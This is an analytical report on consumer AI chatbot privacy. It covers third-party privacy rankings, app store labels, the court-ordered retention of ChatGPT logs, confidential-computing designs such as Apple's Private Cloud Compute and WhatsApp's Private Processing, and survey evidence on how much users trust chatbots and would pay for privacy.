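Incogni is less careful when it summarizes its own results. Its first key finding is that the largest AI platforms are the most invasive, but it ranked ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users, second best and the little-known Kimi among the worst three. The finding fits Microsoft and Meta better. Each has one broad policy for many products, and Incogni admits that such policies may overstate what the chatbots themselves collect.

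Incogni also contradicts itself about Claude. In one passage, it reports that Anthropic's documents in March 2026 described training as something users could choose to allow, and that a July update to the privacy policy says Anthropic uses their input unless they opt out. The July wording describes more plainly a setting that had been on by default since 2025. Yet Incogni's summary of Anthropic, further down the page, still calls the arrangement opt-in.

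### Cybernews and the 63 percent

The news site Cybernews published a much larger ranking in August 2026, covering 500 AI companies in 36 countries, including makers of products from chatbots to music generators. Its best-known result, reported in Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?*, is that 63% of the companies do not clearly disclose whether they train on customer data. Sixty-five percent do not state how long they keep data.

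The 63% combines the 42% of companies (210) whose privacy policies contain nothing about training on user data and the 21% (105) whose policies contain only vague language about it. Electronic Specifier and Compare the Cloud's *Two Thirds of AI Companies Won't Tell You Whether They Train* both describe these figures as percentages of the companies that failed the test, but they must be percentages of all 500 companies because they add up to 63%.

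Some coverage of the Cybernews study changed what the 63% figure meant. Chen (2026), in *AI Privacy Gap Found in 63% of Free AI Tools Character*, used the headline "63% of Free AI Tools Hide User Data Training". Cybernews had studied companies, not free tools, and a company that doesn't mention training may not be doing any. Orosa, in *Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Firms, Security Only Averages 32 of 100*, told advertising agencies that in about two cases out of three, no one knows what happens to client material that staff give a chatbot. This would follow only if people used all 500 companies equally. A handful of developers account for most chatbot use in the United States, and most of them disclose that they train on consumer chats.

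Orosa explains much better how the ranking works. Public reviews make up 35% of a company's overall score, and security makes up 20%. For security, Cybernews checks only whether the company has a bug bounty (a reward for outsiders who report flaws), a recognised security certificate and a web page about trust. A company with none of these scores zero on security, even if its internal security is excellent. The privacy score measures how clearly a company explains itself in its policy, and nine of the top ten companies got a perfect 100.

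Gemini came first overall in the Cybernews study, although Incogni claims it is one of the riskier chatbots. This is partly because a company can be clear about using a lot of data. But the rankings also differ on clarity. Compare the Cloud reports that larger companies had clearer policies in the Cybernews study, while Incogni put Microsoft and Meta at the bottom for transparency and complained that getting specific answers out of Google's policies can be hard. Some of this difference probably comes from which companies each study compared. Google's policies may look excellent beside those of a ten-person music start-up but worse beside OpenAI's.

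### Who publishes the rankings

Incogni sells subscriptions to a service that asks data brokers to delete its customers' personal information. It benefits when people worry about where their data goes, and one of its complaints about Microsoft is that the company buys from data brokers. Surfshark, which sells virtual private networks and other security software, created Incogni and later merged with Nord Security.

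Cybernews belongs to Mediatech, which also employs two of the four people on the ranking's advisory board. Mediatech, Surfshark and Nord Security all appear among the businesses that Tesonet, a Lithuanian investment group, founded or helped to grow. The two rankings therefore come from companies with a common backer, though a reader who sees both might think they are unrelated.

DuckDuckGo and Proton also publish material about chatbot privacy, and they compete with the chatbots more directly, so both gain if a reader leaves ChatGPT. DuckDuckGo earns most of its money from search ads that don't depend on a profile of the user, and it offers access to other companies' models through Duck.ai. Proton sells encrypted email and storage and has its own chatbot, Lumo.

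Incogni's commercial interest is a reason to check its findings, and those about training defaults mostly agree with the findings of King and colleagues and Christakis, who sell no rival product. A commercial interest is more likely to affect what a publisher chooses to measure and what its headline says. It can't fully explain those choices either, since two related publishers gave opposite impressions of Gemini.

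### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple's App Store and Google Play show a short privacy label for each app, listing the kinds of data the app collects and what the developer uses them for. The developer fills in the label, so it is still the company's own statement, though the store sets the format.

Incogni compared the labels of 12 chatbot apps. Seven disclosed that they collect email addresses and five that they collect phone numbers. On the iPhone, Gemini and Meta AI disclosed collecting what Apple calls sensitive information, a category that can include religion, sexual orientation and disability. Only the makers of Kimi and Copilot said they use data to track people.

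Copilot also provides the clearest evidence that labels can be wrong. Microsoft stated on Google Play that the app neither collects nor shares any user data, but stated on Apple's store that it does both. Incogni assumed that the Google Play label was a mistake and used the Apple answers for both versions, which seems right because the chatbot runs on Microsoft's servers. Incogni considers Copilot one of the three worst chatbots for privacy, but anyone who checked only Google Play would have seen one of the best possible labels.

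Comparing two labels can expose an error in this way, but it can't confirm that a label is accurate, because two matching labels could both be wrong. To check a label's accuracy, a researcher has to record what the app sends from the phone and to whom, and even that won't show what the company does with a conversation once it reaches the server.

Privacy labels are also easy to misread. According to Incogni, the iPhone apps for ChatGPT, Copilot and Meta AI disclose that some user data helps third-party advertisers. Incogni then claims that all three share data with those advertisers. The disclosure doesn't establish this, because Apple's category for third-party advertising covers apps that only display other companies' ads as well as apps that pass data to those companies. ChatGPT's label is therefore consistent with OpenAI's promise that advertisers receive only totals, although Incogni's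 claim is not.

xAI trains on Grok conversations by default, yet Grok's iPhone app is one of the most privacy-friendly in Incogni's sample, judging by its privacy label. The label can look mild because it lists types of data and broad purposes, but not how long xAI keeps a conversation or which models the conversation will help train.

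## Guarantees that can be enforced or checked

Outsiders can't see what most chatbot companies, including xAI, do with a conversation on their servers. A company that spends money on protecting its users can therefore look just like one that only claims to. This is bad for users and for the careful company, which pays for protections it can't prove it has.

George Akerlof described this problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a "lemon" will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of sound cars won't sell at that price, so the cars left on the market get worse and offers fall again. Privacy is even harder to judge, because the buyer of a lemon usually finds out when it breaks down, but a user whose conversation a contractor has read will probably never know.

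Suppose that real privacy costs a chatbot company $3 per user per month, mostly in lost advertising and training data, and that users would pay $6 a month extra if they were certain of getting it. These figures are invented, although Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, did find in an experiment that American users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their chats. Many companies claim to offer privacy, but only some of them do. A user who can't tell which is which will pay $6 multiplied by the share of claims that are true:

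| Share of privacy claims that are true | Most that a user will pay extra | Honest company's monthly gain per user |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.00 | $3.00 |
| 80% | $4.80 | $1.80 |
| 50% | $3.00 | $0.00 |
| 40% | $2.40 | −$0.60 |

When 40% of privacy claims are true, an honest company loses 60 cents a month on each user, while a company that makes the same claim and ignores it collects $2.40 without spending anything on protections. The honest company eventually drops its protections or leaves the market. That lowers the share of true claims, and the extra amount users pay for privacy falls too, until they pay nothing extra and nobody sells real privacy. This happens even though users value the privacy at twice what it costs to provide.

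The example assumes that companies never get caught. If they sometimes do, a company that charges for privacy has to compare the cost of delivering it, $36 per user per year, with the expected penalty for cheating. With a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, cheating is profitable unless the penalty is more than $360 per user. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, the penalty has to be more than $3,600. Customers can discourage cheating by negotiating a contract with serious penalties, or by using a service whose design makes cheating hard to hide. Businesses mostly rely on contracts.

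### What businesses get in writing

A promise to businesses not to train on their data is harder to withdraw than the same promise to consumers, because a customer with thousands of employees can refuse new terms, sue if the company breaks existing ones, or switch to another provider. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in 2025, the changes did not apply to its commercial products.

European law strengthens these contracts. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer may use it only on the customer's documented instructions, as Christakis points out. The supplier must also allow audits. Audits make a broken promise more likely to be discovered, but few customers have the skills to inspect an AI company's servers, and many probably accept a certificate from an outside auditor instead.

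Buyers' demands depend largely on their legal duties. An American hospital needs a HIPAA agreement with any supplier that handles patient records, and a European bank may insist on processing within the EU. Cloud companies can often meet these demands more easily than AI developers can. A hospital that already keeps its records with Amazon can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service without a separate HIPAA agreement with Anthropic. Google's cloud gives customers the option of using Claude with processing only in the EU.

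Zero data retention goes further than a promise to delete, because it leaves nothing for a thief, an employee or a court to find later. The difference mattered in 2025, when a court stopped OpenAI from deleting data. The customer still has to take the provider's word that it discards the text.

### The New York Times and the chat logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's work without paying. In May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep all its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for copyright violations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that the order, from Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, covered even deleted and temporary chats. While the order was in force, OpenAI couldn't keep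 its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days.

OpenAI told customers that the order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, to ChatGPT Edu (its version for universities), or to API customers with zero data retention. It did apply to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to other API customers. Team was a business plan, and OpenAI didn't train on its chats by default, but that didn't help a small firm that wanted its chats deleted. Among the exempt customers, those with zero data retention were better protected because they had no stored chats to preserve. Enterprise customers did have chats on OpenAI's servers, and a broader order could have reached them.

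OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection and suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for a legal process. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he also thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they had been using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

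According to TechRound, Wang signed an order on October 9, 2025, that ended the duty to keep new chats as of September 26. Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that logs OpenAI had already saved stayed accessible for the case, and that the company had to keep saving data from certain flagged accounts. Someone who deleted a chat in July 2025 therefore did not benefit from the change.

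The publishers also wanted to read the chats. On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to produce only the conversations that a search showed involved the publishers, but Wang refused, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Her reason, Law360 reports, was that OpenAI had not shown why existing court orders and its own "exhaustive de-identification" would fail to protect users. She declined to reconsider in December, and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

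Even with names removed, a chat can identify someone through details of their illness, job and marriage. The court's protective order limits what the publishers can do with the chats, so the risk to any one user is probably small. The damage to OpenAI's privacy claim seems larger, because OpenAI resisted both demands in court and still had to keep chats that users had deleted and hand over chats that users had thought were private.

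Rivals gained less from this than they might have, because Google and Anthropic also store consumer chats and a judge could issue a similar order against either company.

### Do data terms win contracts?

There is little public evidence that data terms decide which AI company wins a business contract. Good evidence would be deals in which buyers chose a weaker or more expensive model because its data terms were better, but companies rarely publish why they lost a sale. Most large suppliers also now offer similar terms. When every bidder promises not to train on a customer's data, the promise gets a company considered, but the buyer has to choose between them for other reasons.

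In Zou's survey, 72% of paying Microsoft Copilot users had a plan from an employer or school, compared with 21% of paying ChatGPT users. Microsoft already sells email, documents and security tools to many of these organisations, so Copilot is easy to add to an existing contract. Copilot's data terms may also help, but the survey can't separate the two effects.

Strict terms probably matter most to buyers who can't legally accept anything weaker. These buyers can consider only suppliers that offer zero data retention, and can then choose among them on price and model quality. OpenAI's August preview of a system that monitors for misuse without keeping the text suggests that the company takes these buyers seriously.

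### Apple's Private Cloud Compute, step by step

Consumers can't negotiate a contract, but a service can let their devices check some of its claims. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* begins with another form of the lemons problem, in which researchers generally can't verify a cloud AI service's claim that it doesn't log certain data. Apple adds that even an honest company may break such a promise, because a software update can start logging sensitive text by accident. Apple is right on both points, although it benefits from making them about its competitors.

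Suppose that the man with the headaches asks his iPhone to summarise an email from his doctor:

1. **The phone decides where to run the request.** Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, took apart Apple's software and found that proofreading stayed on the device while summarising an email used the servers. The software doesn't tell the user which it has chosen, and it has no setting for using only the device.
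2. **The phone gets anonymous tokens.** Apple signs these without seeing their contents, rather like stamping a sealed envelope. A server can later confirm that the request comes from an eligible device without learning whose device it is.
3. **The phone checks the servers.** Each server provides a signed measurement, which is a short code computed from the exact software it is running. The phone confirms that genuine, certified hardware signed the measurement, and that the measurement appears in a public log from which Apple can't remove entries without detection. This is remote attestation. If the check fails, the phone sends nothing.
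4. **The phone encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.** The request travels through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request, and Apple's systems receive the request without the address.
5. **A server decrypts the email, writes the summary and deletes both.** The server has no remote login for Apple's engineers and no general-purpose logging. It also picks new random encryption keys for its storage each time it restarts, so anything left behind from before becomes unreadable.

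The fifth step is the weak point of any such system. A messaging service such as iMessage can carry text that its operator never decrypts, but a language model has to read the email to summarise it. Users therefore depend on what the software does during the few seconds it has the text.

To let outsiders judge this, Apple promised to publish every production version of the software within 90 days of logging it. It also offers a version that researchers can run on a Mac, publishes some of the source code, and pays for reports of serious flaws. A company that cheated under this system would have to publish the evidence, which greatly raises the chance of getting caught.

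### What remote attestation can't prove

Remote attestation identifies the software on a server but doesn't establish that the software behaves well. Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small demonstration of this difference in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. The paper concerns Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photo came from a real camera. To get the certification, the phone sends the raw image to Private Cloud Compute. Researchers can't install their own software on Apple's servers, so Husain and Nguyen used their own computers instead. They wrote two programs to process photos there and approved both in a simulated public log.

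Both programs passed every check and returned identical files for all 27 test photos, but one also kept about 48 kilobytes of data of the kind a model uses to learn. The researchers used this data to reconstruct, almost perfectly, the 64-by-64-pixel version of the photo that the program had learned from. A phone that checked only whether the software was on the approved list would have accepted either program.

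This is a fair objection to treating attestation as proof of privacy, but it doesn't show that Apple could easily do the same. Husain and Nguyen put the dishonest program on the approved list themselves, whereas Apple would have to publish such a program, and someone might then find the part that keeps the data. This protection depends on how well outsiders can read what Apple publishes. Dittmar and colleagues found that this is difficult, because Apple releases only part of the source code, and researchers can't rebuild the finished programs from it to check that they match.

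Dittmar and colleagues also found places where the service didn't work as Apple had described. They could use some "one-time" tokens two to five times, and the servers accepted tokens from a different Mac. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's published code. These faults mainly weaken Apple's defences against abuse. An extra value stored with each token is a more serious privacy fault because it could link several requests to the same device, although only the server that handles a request receives everything needed to make the link. They did not find a way to read anyone's requests.

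Another researcher found a flaw that came closer to doing so. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, says that an attacker with privileged network access might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple has fixed it, and Cyber Security News reports that the company paid the researcher $150,000. Apple's 2024 claim that user data is never available to anyone else was therefore too strong as a description of every version of the software. Still, an outsider found the flaw and Apple disclosed it, which is much more than users can expect from an ordinary chatbot service.

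### WhatsApp and Incognito Chat

Meta built its own system, Private Processing, so that WhatsApp could summarise messages that Meta isn't supposed to read. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which Meta updated in October 2026, describes a design much like Apple's. Instead of its own hardware, Meta uses AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips that provide trusted execution environments (TEEs), which shield running software from whoever owns the machine. Meta relies on outside companies for two parts of the system. Fastly runs the relay that hides users' addresses, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software.

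Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of high severity. In one case, the server loaded a settings file after taking its measurement. Someone inside Meta could have used that file to run code that copied every message, and the phone's check would still have passed. In another case, attestations did not show when a server had made them. An attacker who broke into one server once could have saved its attestation and keys, set up a fake server elsewhere, and fooled phones indefinitely.

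Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all minor. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work, but that other companies' systems are likely to have the same kinds of flaws. The audit's results are good evidence that it was worth paying for, but weaker evidence that the system has no serious flaws left. The security consultancy NCC Group spent 115 person-days on a separate review of the summary feature, according to its *Public Report* (2025), and cautioned in the full report that no such review could be exhaustive.

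Researchers also can't inspect everything in Meta's system. Meta gives eligible researchers the programs but keeps the models and system prompts (standing instructions to a model) private. The log shows when a model or prompt changes, but not what it contains.

The instructions matter because some information leaves the protected servers. When a question needs current information, the model can write a web search and send it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search company. Meta allows up to five searches per message, each of up to 100 characters, and says it doesn't link them to the user's identity. Users can read the searches afterwards or turn the feature off. But if the man with the headaches left it on, each message could lead to searches that sent Meta up to 500 characters about his symptoms, and the model would write them under instructions that outsiders can't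 read.

Meta later used the same technology for a chatbot. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* announced Incognito Chat, in which messages disappear by default and "no one — not even Meta — can read your conversations". Meta pointed out that other companies can still see the questions and answers in their incognito modes. That's a reasonable criticism of ChatGPT's temporary chats and of Meta's own standard chatbot.

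Incognito Chat might also avoid an order like the one against OpenAI, because Meta would have no saved chats to hand over. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* claims that nobody can use a subpoena to get users' questions from such systems, but The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* notes that no court has tested this. A judge who could order OpenAI to stop deleting chats might also order Meta to start saving them. Meta would then have to change its software and log the new version, so it should at least be unable to comply in secret.

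### Google and Anthropic

In November 2025, Google launched Private AI Compute, which runs on Google's own chips. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the system lets Gemini models in the cloud handle sensitive data that people might expect to stay on their phones. Google doesn't treat standard Gemini chats the same way, and saves them by default.

NCC Group also reviewed parts of this system and, according to The Hacker News (2025), found a way to unmask users under certain conditions by studying the timing of traffic through the relay that hides their addresses. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once that it's hard to pick out one person's traffic, which may well be true but is Google's own assessment.

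Anthropic has published a design rather than launched a consumer service. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out principles and security risks for running models inside protected hardware. Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, says the work also has a second purpose, to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run Claude without paying for it.

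This second purpose could help with the lemons problem. If the same hardware protects both users' chats and an expensive model, an AI company has a reason to buy it even when users won't pay extra for privacy. The essay on private clouds makes a similar point and gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027. Until Anthropic does, its claims about Claude's privacy depend on policies and contracts.

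### Where Gemini fits into Apple's claim

In June 2026 Apple announced that it had used the technology behind Google's Gemini to build its new models, and that some requests would run in Google's data centres. This seems to be a retreat from its position in 2024, when it called its own custom-built server the "root of trust" for the whole system.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that an iPhone will still send data only to software that Apple has approved, even when the server belongs to Google. Apple keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system. For parts that could leak data, the phone relies on checks from at least two independent hardware makers, so one compromised supplier shouldn't be enough to expose the data. Google's engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies wrote open-source software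 for the host machines so that others can inspect it.

If all this works as described, using Gemini technology doesn't give Google access to what people ask their iPhones. But users now have to trust more companies. The Google Cloud version depends on Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip, as well as on Apple. Husain and Nguyen note that the extra suppliers provide independent checks but also add software and supply chains that could fail.

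Apple said that the Google servers would gradually get the full set of protections over a summer preview period, so early users may have had less protection than the name Private Cloud Compute implied. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple kept its own servers running alongside Google's, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms. Axios reports that Apple's protections don't apply when a user chooses to send a request to an outside service such as ChatGPT.

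The deal probably made Apple's products more competitive. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's previous server model on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro Preview outperformed it by 16.7% to 22.8%. Private processing doesn't seem to explain the gap, since Google runs its most capable Gemini models in a similar system.

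The deal may also make Apple's privacy less distinctive. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say all Google Cloud customers will benefit from the work, and those customers could include Apple's competitors.

### What private processing costs, and Sealed Mode

A service that keeps no record of requests can't easily personalise its answers. Axios notes that Apple's approach can limit how much history the company keeps for this purpose. The approach also prevents Apple from learning from people's requests or using them to choose ads, and its staff can't inspect a bad answer to find out what went wrong.

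Companies can recover some of the lost personalisation. In WhatsApp's system, the phone stores the conversation and resends it with each new message, so the model can follow a long discussion even though the server keeps nothing. A company could handle memory the same way, with a file of facts that stays on the user's device. This would make it harder to use the same memory on a new phone or a laptop, and would make each request longer.

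Christakis proposes a compromise called Sealed Mode. A chatbot company would offer at least one clearly labelled place for sensitive subjects, beginning with health and mental wellbeing. The company would not train on these conversations, except for narrow safety reasons it defined in advance. It would show no ads there and would not use the chats to choose ads elsewhere. It would delete chats quickly by default. Staff could open a chat only in exceptional cases and under written criteria, and the company would keep permanent access records for independent reviewers.

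Unlike a temporary chat, Sealed Mode could keep a memory. Someone with a long illness could store a medical history there, and read or delete it at any time. The chatbot would use it only in the sealed space. OpenAI's separate health space offered some of this in January 2026, but the company dropped it in July. Because companies can revise their promises, Christakis wants technical limits as well as new terms. He cites Apple's and Meta's systems as evidence that such limits are feasible.

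Christakis leaves open who would check that a company's mode met the standard. The company could declare it, an outside body could certify it, or a data protection authority could award an official seal. Self-declaration would be the cheapest, but it would do little about the lemons problem, since a careless company could make the same declaration. Christakis says that without independent verification, Sealed Mode could become a marketing label.

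Sealed Mode also differs from the systems that inspired it in who can read a conversation. Christakis would let staff read one in exceptional cases, such as a serious safety concern, whereas Apple designed its servers so that staff can never read a request. A company could run automatic safety checks inside the protected servers, and Meta's design already allows for models that classify messages without showing Meta the result. But if a check suggested that a user was in danger, the company would need a way to let a person see the conversation, which could also expose other users' chats. For mental health, where Christakis most wants a sealed space, a company would have to choose between a privacy guarantee with no exceptions and the ability to step in.

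## What users know, whom they trust and what they would pay

Zou's June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants provides the most detailed evidence on what users know about chatbot privacy, which companies they trust and how much they would pay for protection. Zou recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each had used at least one assistant in the previous month.

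People who sign up for Prolific don't mirror AI users in general, so Zou weighted the answers to match the ages and education levels of all American AI users, which Zou estimated from census data and published adoption rates. If Zou had weighted the sample to match all adults instead, ChatGPT's share of main users would have fallen from 58% to 52% and Gemini's would have risen from 25% to 31%. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, people who answer online surveys for money may be more relaxed than others about handing over personal information.

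### Who uses which assistant

Zou counts an assistant as a person's main one if they use it for most of their tasks. The paid plans in this table include those that an employer or school provides.

| Assistant | Know of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Users with a paid plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 32% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 18% |
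| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% | 28% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 21% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Perplexity (an AI search service) | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 31% |

About two-thirds of people who use ChatGPT make it their main assistant, compared with one in five of those who use Claude. In the sample, 43% of people deliberately used different assistants for different tasks.

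Claude is strongest in coding, where it is the main assistant for 33% of users, compared with 39% for ChatGPT. Its share is significantly lower for companionship. People who chose Claude mostly for privacy would presumably favour it for personal matters, so this difference suggests that most of its users chose it for coding.

### Trust in Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini

Between 35% and 37% of each major assistant's users say they trust AI in general, so general trust doesn't favour any one company. Zou found clearer differences by asking people to rank the providers, then comparing each pair among people who had ranked both. Claude beat ChatGPT by 59% to 41% and Gemini by 66% to 34%. ChatGPT beat Gemini by 60% to 40%, and both beat Copilot. The comparison between Claude and ChatGPT included 592 people, so chance alone would rarely produce such a wide split.

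Among Claude's users, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. For ChatGPT and Gemini, the figures among people who didn't use them were 54% and 60%. Zou concludes that Claude has to gain trust through use, while its larger rivals get much of theirs from their well-known brands.

Zou reports that ChatGPT's rating was 24 points higher among users than among non-users, which puts it at about 78% among users. ChatGPT's users trust ChatGPT about as much as Claude's users trust Claude. Claude's gap is wider because people who don't use it rate it lower. The ranking may contribute to this, since someone who uses ChatGPT and Gemini will probably give them two of the three places, leaving one for all the assistants they have never tried.

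The survey also can't show that using Claude makes people trust it. People who already trusted Anthropic may have been more willing to try its product, and some who tried it and didn't trust it may have stopped using it. Zou acknowledges this problem and suggests following people over time. A researcher could also give free Claude subscriptions to randomly chosen people and compare their trust a few months later with everyone else's.

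Even if use builds trust, privacy may not be the reason. When Zou ran the survey, Anthropic had been training on consumer chats by default for about eight months, under terms much like OpenAI's. Users may trust Claude because it has no ads, because they like its answers, or because they think its privacy terms are better than they are.

### Concern, knowledge and protective action

More than 80% of Zou's participants rated their concern about how companies use their conversations at 4 or 5 out of 5. Yet about 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

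Other surveys found similar levels of concern and ignorance. The Next Web (2026) reports that 71% of Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center agreed that AI will make personal data less secure. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 regular users in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2024. Of these users, 54% didn't know that companies could use their data to improve a model, 77% weren't sure whether they could opt out, and just 14% knew that they could. The British and American questions differed too much to show a trend, but two more years of publicity about AI don't seem to have solved the problem.

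Zou then tested which users do the most to protect their privacy. The survey covered five tools: temporary chats, deleting history, memory controls, using an assistant without signing in, and paying for a plan for privacy reasons. Zou used a regression to estimate how the number of tools a person uses changes with one factor, with the other factors held constant.

People who knew the assistant's training policy used an average of 0.34 more tools than otherwise similar people who didn't, or about one extra tool for every three people. Each extra point of concern on the five-point scale was associated with 0.17 more tools, as was having an employer that restricts AI use. Zou calls knowledge the dominant predictor and describes privacy behaviour as "an information problem, not a preference problem".

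This overstates the difference between knowledge and concern. Knowledge is a yes-or-no measure in the regression, while concern has five levels. A person who knows the policy and rates their concern at 3 should use almost exactly as many tools as a similar person who doesn't know it and rates their concern at 5:

- Knowledge adds 0.341 tools.
- Two extra points of concern add 2 × 0.167 = 0.334 tools.

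Going from the lowest level of concern to the highest would add about 0.67 tools, twice the effect of knowledge. The statistical evidence for the two effects is about equally strong.

Zou's better argument for emphasising knowledge is that there is more room to increase it. Most users already rate their concern at 4 or 5, so it can't rise much, whereas about 60% still don't know the basic fact about training. This assumes that knowledge leads to action, but the reverse could also be true. Someone who opens the settings to turn off memory may see the training switch there and learn the policy.

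Two other details weaken the case. Zou's five tools don't include opting out of training, the most obvious response to learning that a company trains on chats, and all the factors together explain only 18% of the variation in how many tools people use. Concern also seems to matter in Britain, at least at work. Grosse and Ebert found that one of their measures of concern predicted which employees most often removed sensitive details before using a chatbot.

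### Putting a price on privacy

To measure willingness to pay, Zou gave each participant six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price and in three features: whether people reviewed conversations, whether the company trained on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Each choice came with a scenario based on a task the participant used AI for, so some people chose with a sensitive subject in mind and others with a trivial one.

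Zou analysed the answers with a conditional logit, a standard model of how people choose between options. It assumes that each plan has a value to the user, made up of the effects of its features and price, plus a random part for everything the researcher can't observe. If V(A) and V(B) are the predictable parts of the values of plans A and B, the chance that a user picks A is:

exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)))

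If the two values are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A becomes more attractive. Zou uses the model to estimate the effects that best fit the choices people made, then divides each feature's effect by the effect of adding one dollar to the price. If human review reduces a plan's attractiveness 11.2 times as much as an extra dollar does, avoiding it is worth $11.20.

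Participants valued having no human review at $11.20 a month, no sponsored answers at $6.46, and no training at $2.97. When Zou asked for the main reason behind each choice, the most common answer was price, at 38%, followed by human review, at 29%.

Suppose a company offers two plans, both without sponsored answers. With the $20-a-month plan, the company doesn't train on chats, but its staff may review them. With the $28 plan, the company trains on chats, but nobody reviews them. The average participant values having no review at $11.20 a month and no training at $2.97. The $28 plan costs $8.00 more, so its net advantage is $11.20 − $2.97 − $8.00 = $0.23. Zou estimates that each dollar changes the chance of choosing a plan by about one percentage point, so roughly 50.2% of people would choose the $28 plan.

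The result changes with the subject of the conversation:

| Type of task | No human review | No training | Extra price | Advantage of the $28 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive | $9.45 | $2.42 | $8.00 | −$0.97 |
| Average | $11.20 | $2.97 | $8.00 | $0.23 |
| Highly sensitive | $15.24 | $4.35 | $8.00 | $2.89 |

People should choose the $20 plan for help with recipes and the $28 plan for discussing a frightening symptom. But even for highly sensitive tasks, only about 53% would choose the $28 plan.

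These values suggest that companies may be advertising the wrong protections. Much of the public argument about chatbot privacy is about training, which people in Zou's experiment would pay least to avoid. They would pay most to avoid human review, yet none of the five companies that Christakis studied rules it out. Private processing can prevent human review, but few people will understand how.

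Anthropic's promise of no ads comes closest to the $6.46 feature, but Zou asked about sponsored content inside answers, and OpenAI says it keeps ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. Avoiding the kind of ads ChatGPT shows may therefore be worth less than $6.46.

Zou suggests that people mind an employer, contractor or government official reading their words much more than a model learning from them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, found a similar fear of human readers among 354 Americans who use chatbots for emotional support. But the readers they worried about were often partners, relatives and friends who might pick up their phone, and a promise that staff won't read conversations doesn't protect against them. This worry may be why they considered an extra login step about as protective as the ability to delete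 a chat.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

The participants didn't spend any money, which made it easier to choose a more expensive plan. Zou calculates every value by dividing by the effect of price, so if real buyers cared twice as much about price and the same amount about privacy, all three values would halve, and avoiding human review would be worth $5.60. The order of the features would stay the same, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts.

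The share of users who subscribe is another reason to doubt the amounts. The three features together come to $20.63 a month, more than the price of the $20 plan in the example. Only 25% of ChatGPT's users pay for a plan of their own, even though it includes extra capabilities, so it seems unlikely that the average user would pay more than $20 for privacy alone.

Zou also left out the choices in which people took neither plan, so the values describe people who would subscribe to a plan. The values also varied widely between users. Among the most concerned, avoiding training was worth almost $7 and avoiding human review more than $15. A small company could do well by serving only these people, even if most users wouldn't pay.

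Zou works for Profound, a commercial firm, so it would be useful for another team to repeat the experiment, preferably with real subscriptions. The affiliation doesn't justify dismissing the results, and the paper explains its methods in detail. Zou's participants could also take each plan's features for granted, whereas customers in a real market would have trouble checking whether they had got the privacy they paid for.

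### Known and uncertain risks

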